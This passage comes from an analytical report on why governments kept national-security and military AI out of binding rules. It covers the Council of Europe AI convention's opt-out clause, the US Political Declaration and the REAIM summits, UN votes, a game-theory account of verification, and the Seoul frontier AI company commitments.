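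The final text also dropped the word "essential", which would have let critics argue that some security interests were too minor to justify an exception. An intelligence agency's wish to recruit faster, for example, has some connection with national security but is hardly an essential security interest. The required link between the activity and the interest became looser too. Option A covered the use of AI "to protect" security interests, while the final text covers activities "related to the protection of" those interests. Software that ranks the agency's job applicants does not itself protect the country, but a government could plausibly describe it as related to that protection.

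The effect of removing the reference to foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence is less certain. The word "including" had made these examples, not limits, so domestic security work could have qualified under option A too. Without the examples, however, it is harder to tell what the drafters had in mind.

Adding the word "its" narrowed the state's duties. Option A required respect for "democratic institutions and processes", while the final text refers to a party's respect for "its" institutions and processes. A security service that used AI to interfere in a foreign election would not clearly violate the final wording, though it might break other rules of international law.

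Some of the changes went against the security services. The final text dropped option B's self-judging wording, so a party cannot cite the text to claim that its own view of necessity is final. It also kept the requirement to respect democratic institutions, which options A2, B and C lacked. Hoxtell counts the wording on international law and democratic institutions as a victory for civil society. That seems generous, because all four December options already referred to international law, three of them in firmer terms than the final text.

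### An opt-out that some lawyers call a blanket exemption

Article 3(2) is an opt-out clause, whereas defence is excluded from the treaty's scope. The French version makes the same distinction. A parliament could apply the treaty to some of its intelligence services' activities, such as vetting staff, but not to the interception of messages.

Several commentators describe the clause as broader. Babická and Giacomin (2024) call it a "blanket exemption" in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, which they wrote at the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation of lawyers. They mainly object that a state can withdraw a whole category of activity without showing, case by case, that this is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights usually asks governments to show this when they restrict a right on security grounds,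 although Babická and Giacomin acknowledge that the Court has not been consistent. Hoxtell similarly writes that Article 3 excludes national security from the treaty's coverage.

The phrase "blanket exemption" misdescribes the clause's legal form, and Babická and Giacomin also misquote the clause as covering "national interests", a much wider term than national security interests. But the phrase fairly describes what a government can do under the clause. A party may leave out all its security AI, and Article 3(2) requires no declaration like the one on private companies, so other states and the public may never learn whether a government has used the opt-out, or for which systems.

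According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the exception applies only in so far as an activity relates to national security, and a dual-use system stays within the treaty when a state intends it for other purposes. The report also says that the exception applies "regardless of the type of entities" involved, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can fall outside the treaty along with the service. The AI Act's exclusion contains almost the same phrase, which suggests that the EU's negotiators influenced the text.

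### The American and European positions

Drawing on interviews with participants, Hoxtell reports that the European Commission insisted on excluding national-security uses of AI from the treaty, while American officials argued for covering them. The American position is surprising, given the country's large intelligence agencies.

According to Hoxtell, the Americans had two reasons. First, any government could eventually apply to join the treaty, including governments that disregard human rights. If the treaty covered security services, a country such as China would have to accept limits on its own services or stay out. Second, American officials thought the treaty might become a global standard, in which case states that respect human rights should not use national security as an excuse for exceptions. The Biden administration hoped more generally that democracies would agree on how governments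 should use AI, and saw the treaty partly as a tool in its rivalry with China.

The Commission's position followed from the AI Act. Hoxtell reports that the Commission had no mandate to cover national security and that it "firmly held" that the treaty must follow the Act's approach. The lack of a mandate would fit the legal explanation as well as the political one, because a negotiator without a mandate cannot agree to cover a subject. But insisting on the Act's approach means demanding the exclusion as a condition for agreement.

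In the end the United States accepted that "the EU and other states" could not change their position. Hoxtell does not name the other states, so it is unclear whether the United Kingdom, for example, also wanted the exclusion. The EU's position would have been hard to overcome in any case, because its members held 27 of the committee's 46 votes. To keep them united, the Commission cited their duty of sincere cooperation, an EU rule that requires member states to support the Union's position.

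The timing fits this account. The December draft, dated less than two weeks after the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act, still had four options on national security. By March the treaty had a single clause, wider in some respects than three of those options. The change could reflect a firmer European position after the deal on the Act, or a compromise with the unknown supporters of option B.

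Babická and Giacomin gave a similar account of the Commission before Hoxtell interviewed anyone. They reported that it lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, to align the treaty with the AI Act. They did not mention an American position on security.

### The separate dispute over companies

Press and civil-society accounts from the time of the talks often described the United States as the country weakening the treaty. Hoxtell cites a June 2023 Euractiv article whose headline describes the Americans as pushing "to water down" the text. This was accurate with regard to private companies. Babická and Giacomin, citing media reports, say that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the treaty to public authorities and private actors working for them. Hoxtell also names Canada as a supporter of the American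 position.

American negotiators told the others from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on public-sector uses of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the president's existing powers mainly reached federal agencies and their contractors. The Commission resisted, arguing that companies could endanger human rights as much as governments could. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also wanted private actors covered. As a result, Article 3(1) lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The Commission did secure a requirement that each party declare its choice.

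Campaigners fought both exemptions at once, so a reader could easily confuse the two disputes and conclude that the same governments wanted both. Civil-society groups objected to a security exemption in July 2023, in a joint statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital-rights group. That September, ECNL (2023) argued against blanket exceptions. Before the final plenary, a statement published by ECNL (2024) warned that the treaty risked giving companies "a free pass" and also raised national security and defence.

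The December draft treats the disputes separately. It sets out three options on companies and research, then lists security clauses that could be added to any of them. Governments could therefore have covered companies without covering intelligence services, or the reverse. According to Hoxtell, the EU preferred to cover companies and leave out intelligence services, while the United States preferred the reverse.

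Each side got the exemption it cared about most, and both exemptions took their final form in the same three months. Hoxtell does not report that the Commission gave way on companies in return for the Americans giving way on security, although the outcome looks like such an exchange. The Commission also had little to offer in a deal, since its mandate did not allow it to concede coverage of national security. The two compromises may have come last because they were the hardest.

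### How far the interviews can carry this account

Hoxtell interviewed seven people in July and August 2025, more than a year after the negotiators finished the text. The report identifies them only as a government participant in the talks, two members of the committee's bureau (its steering group), a Commission representative, a civil-society representative, an AI expert and a private-sector representative.

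The account of the American position on security rests on two of the witnesses, the government participant and the civil-society representative. Only the civil-society representative said that covering national security would keep out countries such as China. Civil society had no seat in the drafting group, so the representative may have heard this argument in a plenary session or at second hand. Hoxtell does not say which government the other witness served. If it was the American government, the witness had an interest in presenting its position as principled, especially after a change of administration.

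The drafts neither confirm nor rule out the American position. No option in the December text would have covered national security without some kind of exception. If American officials had asked for full coverage, they had either dropped the request by then or failed to get it into the draft. They may instead have wanted coverage with limits, as in option C. They may also have argued for coverage knowing that the EU would refuse, in which case there would have been little risk in holding the position. But the position fits their wider approach, since the administration had authority over federal agencies and wanted the treaty to concentrate on governments' use of AI.

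The evidence about the Commission is better. The main source on its mandate is a Commission representative, who had reason to place responsibility on the member states but was also well placed to know. Two documents support this account. The Council's decision of November 2022, as quoted by Statewatch, authorised talks on matters within the Union's exclusive competence, which does not include national security. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the EU to join the treaty, in the text from EU Monitor, links the exclusion to the AI Act and to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. Together with Babická and Giacomin's earlier report, this evidence makes it likely that the EU's position decided the matter. It is plausible that the United States wanted the opposite, but establishing that would require a published American proposal or the drafting group's records.

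### Where the bargain fits and where it fails

If states gave up coverage to gain members, the demand for an exclusion should have come from governments that might otherwise have stayed away. In the Framework Convention talks, the main worry was that the United States and its allies outside the EU would not join, and their main condition was about companies. If Hoxtell is right, the most important of these reluctant states asked for more coverage of security. It also wanted strict rules partly to keep some countries out, which conflicts with the aim of gaining members.

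The explanation could still hold if the EU was the party whose agreement was needed. Without the EU's 27 members, a Council of Europe treaty would have lacked most of the countries expected to join, and the Commission could not accept a treaty that covered national security. The EU is also the only signatory that has ratified so far. Hoxtell's government interviewee considered US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, so the exemption for companies may have secured only a US signature.

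The form of Article 3(2) supports this version. It lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty to its security services. Negotiators who wanted many members and as much coverage as possible would sensibly choose such a clause. They would have had less reason to drop "essential" or soften "if" unless some government refused to accept those words, and the available records do not identify one.

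The AI Act fits this explanation less well, because it applies to every EU state and no government could stay out. Some governments might still have made the exclusion a condition of their votes. The Council can adopt such a law by qualified majority, and at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block it. France and the eight governments that backed it on the security exclusion represented more than 40 per cent. They could have blocked the Act if they had all voted against it, although there is no evidence that they threatened to.

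Even where a bargain explains how the exclusion entered a text, it does not explain why governments wanted it. EU states could have given the Commission a wider mandate, or negotiated on national security on their own behalf. They may have insisted on Article 4(2) because they believed security is a matter for the nation state, wanted to keep their security services free of outside scrutiny, or feared falling behind other powers that accept no such limits.

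## Third explanation: rivals will not bind their own military AI

A government that limits its military AI takes a risk if its rivals do not do the same. Its commanders might have to wait for a person to approve a strike while the enemy's software acts in seconds. According to the strategic explanation, states kept defence out of binding AI rules because they could not trust each other to obey them and the checks needed to build that trust would have exposed secrets.

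Under this explanation, governments may refuse to limit their military AI even if they do not want an arms race. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at a summit in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

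### The two-state game

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example from game theory. In this version, two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their own military AI, for example by requiring human approval for every strike. The payoffs in the table are made up, and each state prefers higher numbers.

| | B restrains its military AI | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains its military AI** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
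| **A does not** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by not doing so. If B does not, A gets 0 with restraint and 1 without it. A therefore does better without restraint whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although mutual restraint would give each of them 3. Signing a treaty does not solve the problem by itself, because each state would have the same reason to break it.

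Inspection can change this. Suppose both states promise restraint, and B will drop its own restraint if it catches A cheating. Let p be the probability that B catches A before A gains a lasting advantage. Cheating is worth 4 to A if B doesn't catch it in time and 1 if B does, which averages 4 − 3p. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so A does better to keep it whenever p is above one third. With these numbers, even fairly unreliable inspection would be enough to deter cheating.

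But inspection also reveals some of each state's secrets. Let c be the resulting loss to each state, and suppose that a state bears this loss whether or not it cheats. Mutual restraint is now worth 3 − c, compared with 1 for no agreement, so neither state would sign if c were above 2. More intrusive inspection tends to raise both p and c. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to catch cheating without learning too much about how the weapons work.

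### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Missile silos come close to meeting that condition. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers by treaty and relied largely on satellites to check compliance. A satellite photograph shows that a silo exists but reveals little about the missile inside.

Software has no visible form for inspectors to check. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. A military can copy a model to another site or retrain it the day after an inspection. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show whether the computers inside are working on tank recognition or weather forecasts.

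To learn more, inspectors would need access to the model, its training data and its test results. A rival that learned which vehicles a target-recognition system tends to miss could disguise its own tanks to look like them. An inspection of military AI thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore probably also reveal important secrets.

Jin Liang, a writer for the *Beijing Daily*, makes a similar argument in an article summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin writes that international rules would be extremely hard to verify and enforce because military AI involves sensitive secrets, and that each country worries its adversaries would break the rules. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, quotes a more hopeful view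 of the technology from Mallory Stewart, then a US assistant secretary of state, who said AI could help "solve complex verification challenges".

States sometimes make binding rules even when compliance is hard to check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, as the two-state game predicts. But governments still accepted a legal duty without a means of checking it, so the strategic explanation accounts better for the lack of inspections in AI agreements than for the lack of any binding duty.

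### The Political Declaration's ten measures

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is the best test of this explanation, because the governments behind it did not lack the legal competence to go further. Its final text contains ten measures.

| Measure | What states should do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their military organisations adopt and implement the principles | Development, deployment and use |
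| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use within international law | Use |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | Development and deployment |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | No stage named |
| E | Ensure that personnel take appropriate care | Development, deployment and use |
| F | Use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can audit | Development |
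| G | Train the people who use systems or approve their use | Use |
| H | Give each system well-defined uses and design it for them | Development |
| I | Test systems throughout their lives and monitor those that keep learning | Development to use |
| J | Provide safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that misbehaves | Development to use |

The measures cover far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that "military AI capabilities" include payroll software, systems for recruiting and promoting staff, and tools that combine intelligence data. Both worked at the Pentagon, and Steene helped develop the declaration, so their commentary is good evidence of what the American side intended. Other endorsers may read the text differently.

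Steene and Jenks point out that measure C covers development and deployment but not use. Under this measure, senior officials should review a high-consequence system before the armed forces receive it, but they need not approve each operation that uses it. The measures on development mostly concern how carefully a military works. Under them, a military should document and test its systems and give them clear purposes, but the measures do not limit what a system may be able to do. A state could follow all ten measures and still build the most capable autonomous weapon in the world, provided it could use the weapon lawfully.

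The declaration has no provision for inspection. Under Measure F, systems should be auditable, but only by a state's "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks write that the drafters did not intend anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to audit its systems. This limit is the clearest support in the text for the argument about secrecy, since the drafters thought auditing useful but kept it within each state.

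The text also sets no thresholds. Measure C applies to "high-consequence applications", but the text does not define these by potential harm, degree of autonomy or the computing power used in training. Words such as "appropriate" leave much of the rest to each government. Endorsers face no penalty for ignoring the measures, and there is no procedure for removing them from the list.

The text barely provides for reporting. It sets no deadline for the information endorsers promise to release and names no body to receive it. Secrecy is a weaker explanation here, because an annual report on policies and training need not describe any particular system. The Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomy in weapons, including the rules for senior review that Steene and Jenks cite as an example of measure C. A duty to publish such documents would have placed little burden on the United States.

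Some campaigners suspected that the United States had another motive for making the declaration voluntary. By 2023 a clear majority of the states discussing autonomous weapons wanted a binding instrument, according to *The United States Unveils*, while the United States preferred non-binding statements about existing law. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the February version of the declaration an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty. That motive is compatible with the strategic explanation, because a state that fears binding limits has a reason to offer a voluntary alternative.

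### From the February text to the November text

The United States announced the declaration on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, and published a revised version that November. The February version had twelve practices, listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. In the November version, one of the twelve, on continuing discussions, became a general commitment, and another no longer appeared.

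The missing practice was that states should "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had described it as a central proposal of the February text. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons, and Steene and Jenks, who comment on each of the ten measures, do not discuss the omission. The drafters may have wanted measures that every endorser could carry out, since most states have no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed ally may also have objected, but there is no public record of this.

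Other changes loosened the text. In February, states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI, but the November version dropped "publish". It also dropped a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a suggestion that states discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. "Auditable" became auditable by a state's own defence personnel. One change tightened it, by adding a promise to release information about implementation, which is not among the February pledges that Inside Unmanned Systems lists.

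At the end of October 2023, *The United States Unveils* noted that no endorsing states had been announced, but two days later there were 32. The looser wording may have helped persuade them, although the State Department may have been waiting for a final text before announcing any.

### Endorsements and the military powers that stayed out

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the 32 endorsements on 1 November. The number had risen to 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article for the Defense Department's news service. It reached 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a notice from the American law firm Akin Gump. The official and press accounts cited here give no later count.

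Most of the large military powers outside the American alliance system, including India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, are not among the endorsers that the U.S. State Department (2023) listed that November. Israel's absence is notable because it is a close American partner with an advanced defence industry.

Some websites wrongly list China as an endorser of the American declaration. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023, described China as "notably absent", and China's own documents are consistent with this. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' submission to the UN on military AI, cites a 2021 Chinese position paper and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but not the declaration. The ministry's list of its AI positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, also omits the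 declaration.

The error may come from the summit in The Hague, where China was among the 57 governments that agreed to the summit's short, general "call to action". The United States unveiled its declaration at the same event, and a reader could easily confuse the two texts' supporters.

The declaration's endorsers were active for at least its first year. Akin Gump reported that the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the endorsers' first plenary meeting in March 2024. The endorsers planned three working groups, with the United States, Canada, Austria, Portugal and Bahrain as chairs. They also explained their work at a UN side event, recorded in UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

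Since 2025 there has been little public sign of further work on the declaration, and no sign that the United States has formally withdrawn. But when the American delegation explained a vote at the UN in late 2025, it defended its record on military AI by citing the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles, and did not mention the declaration. This suggests that the government may no longer have regarded the declaration as a main achievement.

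### The summit in A Coruña

The Hague meeting was the first in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The next summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a non-binding "blueprint for action" endorsed by around 60 states, including the United States but not China. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

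The text, published as *Pathways to Action* by REAIM (2026), is somewhat more demanding than the Political Declaration. It recommends audit trails, mechanisms for reporting incidents, risk assessments before deployment and a national official responsible for military AI. It also suggests that states visit each other's facilities and share their methods for legal reviews. But these exchanges are voluntary, and it recommends them only where they are "consistent with national security". The endorsers could therefore support openness without deciding in advance what they would show. The text does not mention nuclear weapons.

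Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. But several people at the summit said that tense relations between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of those relations, made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements.

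The list of endorsers later grew to 45, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). It includes France, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not India, Israel or Russia. Latvia and Lithuania, which endorsed the Political Declaration in 2023, are also missing. Both border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so their absence could reflect fear of Russia, deference to the United States or neither.

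The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit, which Geopolitechs translated, gives no reason for not signing. It reports that Li Chijiang, who led the delegation, urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN's role. Li also said China would continue to develop military AI in line with its security needs and would not engage in an arms race.

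Jin's article in the *Beijing Daily* offers reasons, but they are a journalist's interpretation, not an official statement. Jin argues that China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, thought the text could protect the lead of countries that had developed military AI early, and wanted room to keep catching up. Jin attributes the American refusal to a wish to preserve that lead. On this reading, both countries had something to lose from restraint.

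The US government stated its reasons most clearly three months before the summit, in its *Explanation of vote* on a UN resolution about military AI. It said it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could lead to centralised control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters", violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It did not mention China, Russia or the difficulty of verification. It also said it welcomed engagement outside the UN, so its objection to the UN cannot explain why it turned down the A Coruña text, which was not a UN document.

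### Separate military and civilian tracks at the UN

At the UN, states have separated military AI from other AI issues. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes "a clear separation" between the two. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both with mandates limited to non-military uses.

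Newer drafts also separate military from non-military uses. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the resolution concerns non-military uses. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) says that the draft was Russian and left out military uses. The United States and the EU objected to the draft. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

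The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, also handles military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a resolution on the subject each year since 2024. In the 2024 committee vote, 165 states voted in favour and only North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States was among the supporters. A year later it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). China neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained when the full Assembly adopted it. The UN adopted the resolution for a third year in 2026, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third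 year* (2026).

The 2025 resolution asked for little, mainly three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States did not attend the talks, held in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures ranging from information exchanges to a legal ban on AI in targeting, and that Russia firmly opposed anything binding. China's disarmament ambassador called for human control of weapons and a framework with universal participation and consensus, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Under a consensus rule, any major power could block a limit it disliked, so China risks little by calling for such a framework.

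States have discussed autonomous weapons for longer, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The latest round ended in November 2026, with states agreeing to continue talks and aiming to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). According to CNA's report under the same title (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the text and left open whether any rules would be binding.

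At the General Assembly's request, the UN Secretary-General collected written submissions on military AI other than autonomous weapons and published a report on them in June 2025. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states had less developed positions on the wider subject.

According to their summary of the report, states expected AI to improve intelligence, logistics, cyber defence and the accuracy of military operations. They worried about shorter decision times, loss of human control, accidental escalation and growing technological gaps between countries. Many wanted flexible rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Most called for more dialogue towards some form of governance framework, and their priorities included measures to build transparency and confidence.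 The report also records a concern that initiatives outside the UN, such as the Political Declaration, could fragment the effort.

In its submission, China asks major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage through AI", while recognising each country's "legitimate defense capabilities". It proposes testing systems according to risk, but leaves each country to develop its own laws "based on their national conditions". It does not propose that countries inspect each other's systems. A state that is behind in military AI has good reason to ask the leading state to give up its advantage, so the proposal is consistent with rivalry even if the Chinese government is sincere.

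### Testing the explanation against rivals

The behaviour of the major powers fits the central prediction. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted any binding limit designed for military AI, and none has offered to let the others inspect its systems. Russia has opposed binding measures outright. The United States has preferred voluntary texts or no text at all. China supports global governance in principle but has not endorsed the more specific documents from Seoul and A Coruña.

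Rivalry explains less well why a state would refuse a voluntary pledge. In the two-state game, a state loses by holding back its weapons, and a voluntary pledge does not force it to do that. Signing may still carry some risk, because allies, courts or voters can quote the pledge later. But the United States accepted that risk in 2023 and 2024 and refused it in 2025 and 2026. Its rivalry with China was intense throughout, so rivalry alone cannot explain the change.

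A change of government explains it better. Bruun and colleagues suggest that this and rising geopolitical tension are likely reasons for a similar American shift on autonomous weapons. Klare links the vote on military AI to President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, so rivalry may still have influenced the new policy. But the administration has also opposed UN work unrelated to weapons. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel on non-military AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. Russia and China voted in favour. Fear of losing a military advantage cannot explain the American vote, because the panel is not allowed to study military AI.

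The explanation fits nuclear weapons less well. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither country could easily check the other's command systems, but neither had much to gain by handing that decision to a machine. The payoffs differ from those in the table because a state may prefer restraint here even if its rival shows none. Rivals can therefore agree on some limits without inspection, at least as political statements.

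That shared interest has not produced wider agreement. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations recorded nine votes against it, including those of the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. The demand resembled a clause that the United States put in its own declaration in February 2023 and then removed. The nine governments may have objected to other parts of the resolution, which also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show that they want machines to control such weapons.

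### Exclusions written among allies

The strategic explanation fits the AI Act less well. The Act applies to all 27 EU states at once, so covering military AI would not have given one member an advantage over another. Supporters of the exclusion could reply that the relevant rival was Russia, which the Act would not have bound. That argument is reasonable for weapons but much weaker for a domestic intelligence service that uses AI to screen its own country's residents, because requiring the service to test its system for bias would give Russia little military advantage. Secrecy matters more in this case, but a limitation clause could have protected secret methods while keeping the service under the Act.

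The conduct of the governments that defended the exclusion also counts against the rivalry explanation. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement on behalf of 42 states saying they were ready to move towards negotiations on an instrument for autonomous weapons. The signatories listed by Bruun and colleagues include France and five of the eight governments that had backed it over the AI Act's exclusion (Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Sweden). The statement did not say whether the instrument should be binding, so these governments had not committed themselves to legal limits. But they were willing to negotiate about weapons in a forum that included Russia, China and the United States, though they had refused to let an EU law cover their security services. They seem to have cared at least as much about who made the rules as about falling behind a rival.

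The Framework Convention raises the same difficulty, because American officials reportedly wanted it to cover national security. They may have thought that human-rights duties for intelligence services posed little military risk, while their government kept its pledges on military AI voluntary.

Fear of outsiders can still explain why allies avoided binding limits on their weapons, but not why the Political Declaration also left payroll and recruitment software to voluntary measures. Binding rules on such software would have put the allies at little disadvantage on the battlefield. This fear also does not explain the form of the Seoul Commitments, in which a Chinese company made the same promises as its American competitors and no government made any about its own AI.

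## Fourth explanation: companies were the ones to bind

The Seoul Commitments may omit states' own models for a simpler reason than rivalry or secrecy. In May 2024, companies were building frontier AI and governments were not, so promises about building it had to come from companies. On this view, the omission was not deliberate, because no state had a significant model of its own.

### Why companies were the obvious signatories

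In the spring of 2024 the most capable general-purpose models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5. No ministry or public laboratory was known to have anything comparable. Only the organisation that controls a training run can usefully promise to halt it, and at the time that meant a handful of private firms, most of them American.

Some of those firms had already begun to make such promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the first voluntary safety protocols to September 2023. The Seoul summit spread this practice to more companies. Governments had no similar practice for their own models.

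Getting companies to sign also made it possible to include a Chinese developer without the Chinese government's signature. China sent officials to Seoul, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it among the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement. Zhipu.ai, a Beijing company, still signed the companies' pledge. A pledge about state laboratories would have needed the Chinese and American governments to sign, and might well have got neither signature.

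The companies' promises could also make governments' AI safer, because a government that buys its frontier models instead of training them benefits when the seller tests them properly.

### What the companies promised

The Commitments, which AGORA reproduces in full, have three "outcomes" divided into eight numbered paragraphs. Outcome 1, on managing risk, contains most of the substance. Companies promise to assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, including before they deploy it. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose these thresholds, and monitor how close each model comes to reaching them. If nothing can keep the risk below the thresholds, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

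Outcome 2 concerns accountability within the company, which includes giving staff clear responsibilities and enough resources. Under Outcome 3, on openness, companies should publish how they carry out their promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

A company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered, may evaluate its models, advise on its thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish. The thresholds should also be in line with international agreements that the home government has joined. The words "as appropriate" qualify most of the government's roles, so companies have a lot of discretion over how much to involve their governments.

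The Commitments cover only frontier models, so a similar pledge by governments would not have covered most defence AI, such as a navy's sonar software or an intelligence service's face-recognition tool.

### The twenty signatories

Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the signatories that have not published a safety framework. The table combines this list with METR's count from December 2025.

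| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 | No full safety framework published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | Mistral AI | | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | Technology Innovation Institute |
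| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai | Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai |

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the original deadline. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese companies had published one, which weakens the argument that company pledges work across borders.

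Earlier promises had also gone unmet. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four developers had agreed in 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

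### Two signatories close to a state

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* describes all sixteen original signatories as companies. That is misleading for the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which is effectively a state laboratory. It is the applied-research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. TII is best known abroad for its Falcon language models, but it also works on cryptography, autonomous robots and directed-energy technology.

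G42 is a company, but it has close ties to the state. At the time of the summit, its chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, was a shareholder, and Microsoft had announced a $1.5 billion investment the month before. G42 is privately held, so the size of the state's stake is hard to establish, but the chairman's two posts alone connected the government directly to the company.

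TII's signature partly supports the company explanation, because the organisers apparently wanted whoever built large models to sign, even if a government owned the builder. But it also shows that a state laboratory could sign the text as it stood. The United States could have put forward the Department of Energy's laboratories in the same way, and the United Kingdom its defence laboratory.

The home government's role makes little sense for a state laboratory such as TII, which is supposed to take advice on its thresholds from the government that owns it and send that government the details it withholds from the public. By December 2025 TII had not published a framework, whereas G42 had. TII may have considered its models too far behind the leaders to count as frontier AI. State ownership is probably not the reason, since private firms such as Mistral had not published a framework either.

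Zhipu.ai is another borderline case. It has raised money from Chinese state-backed funds, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it, alleging that it had helped modernise China's military. If that allegation is right, a signatory of the Commitments was already contributing to a state's military AI.

### What the governments promised

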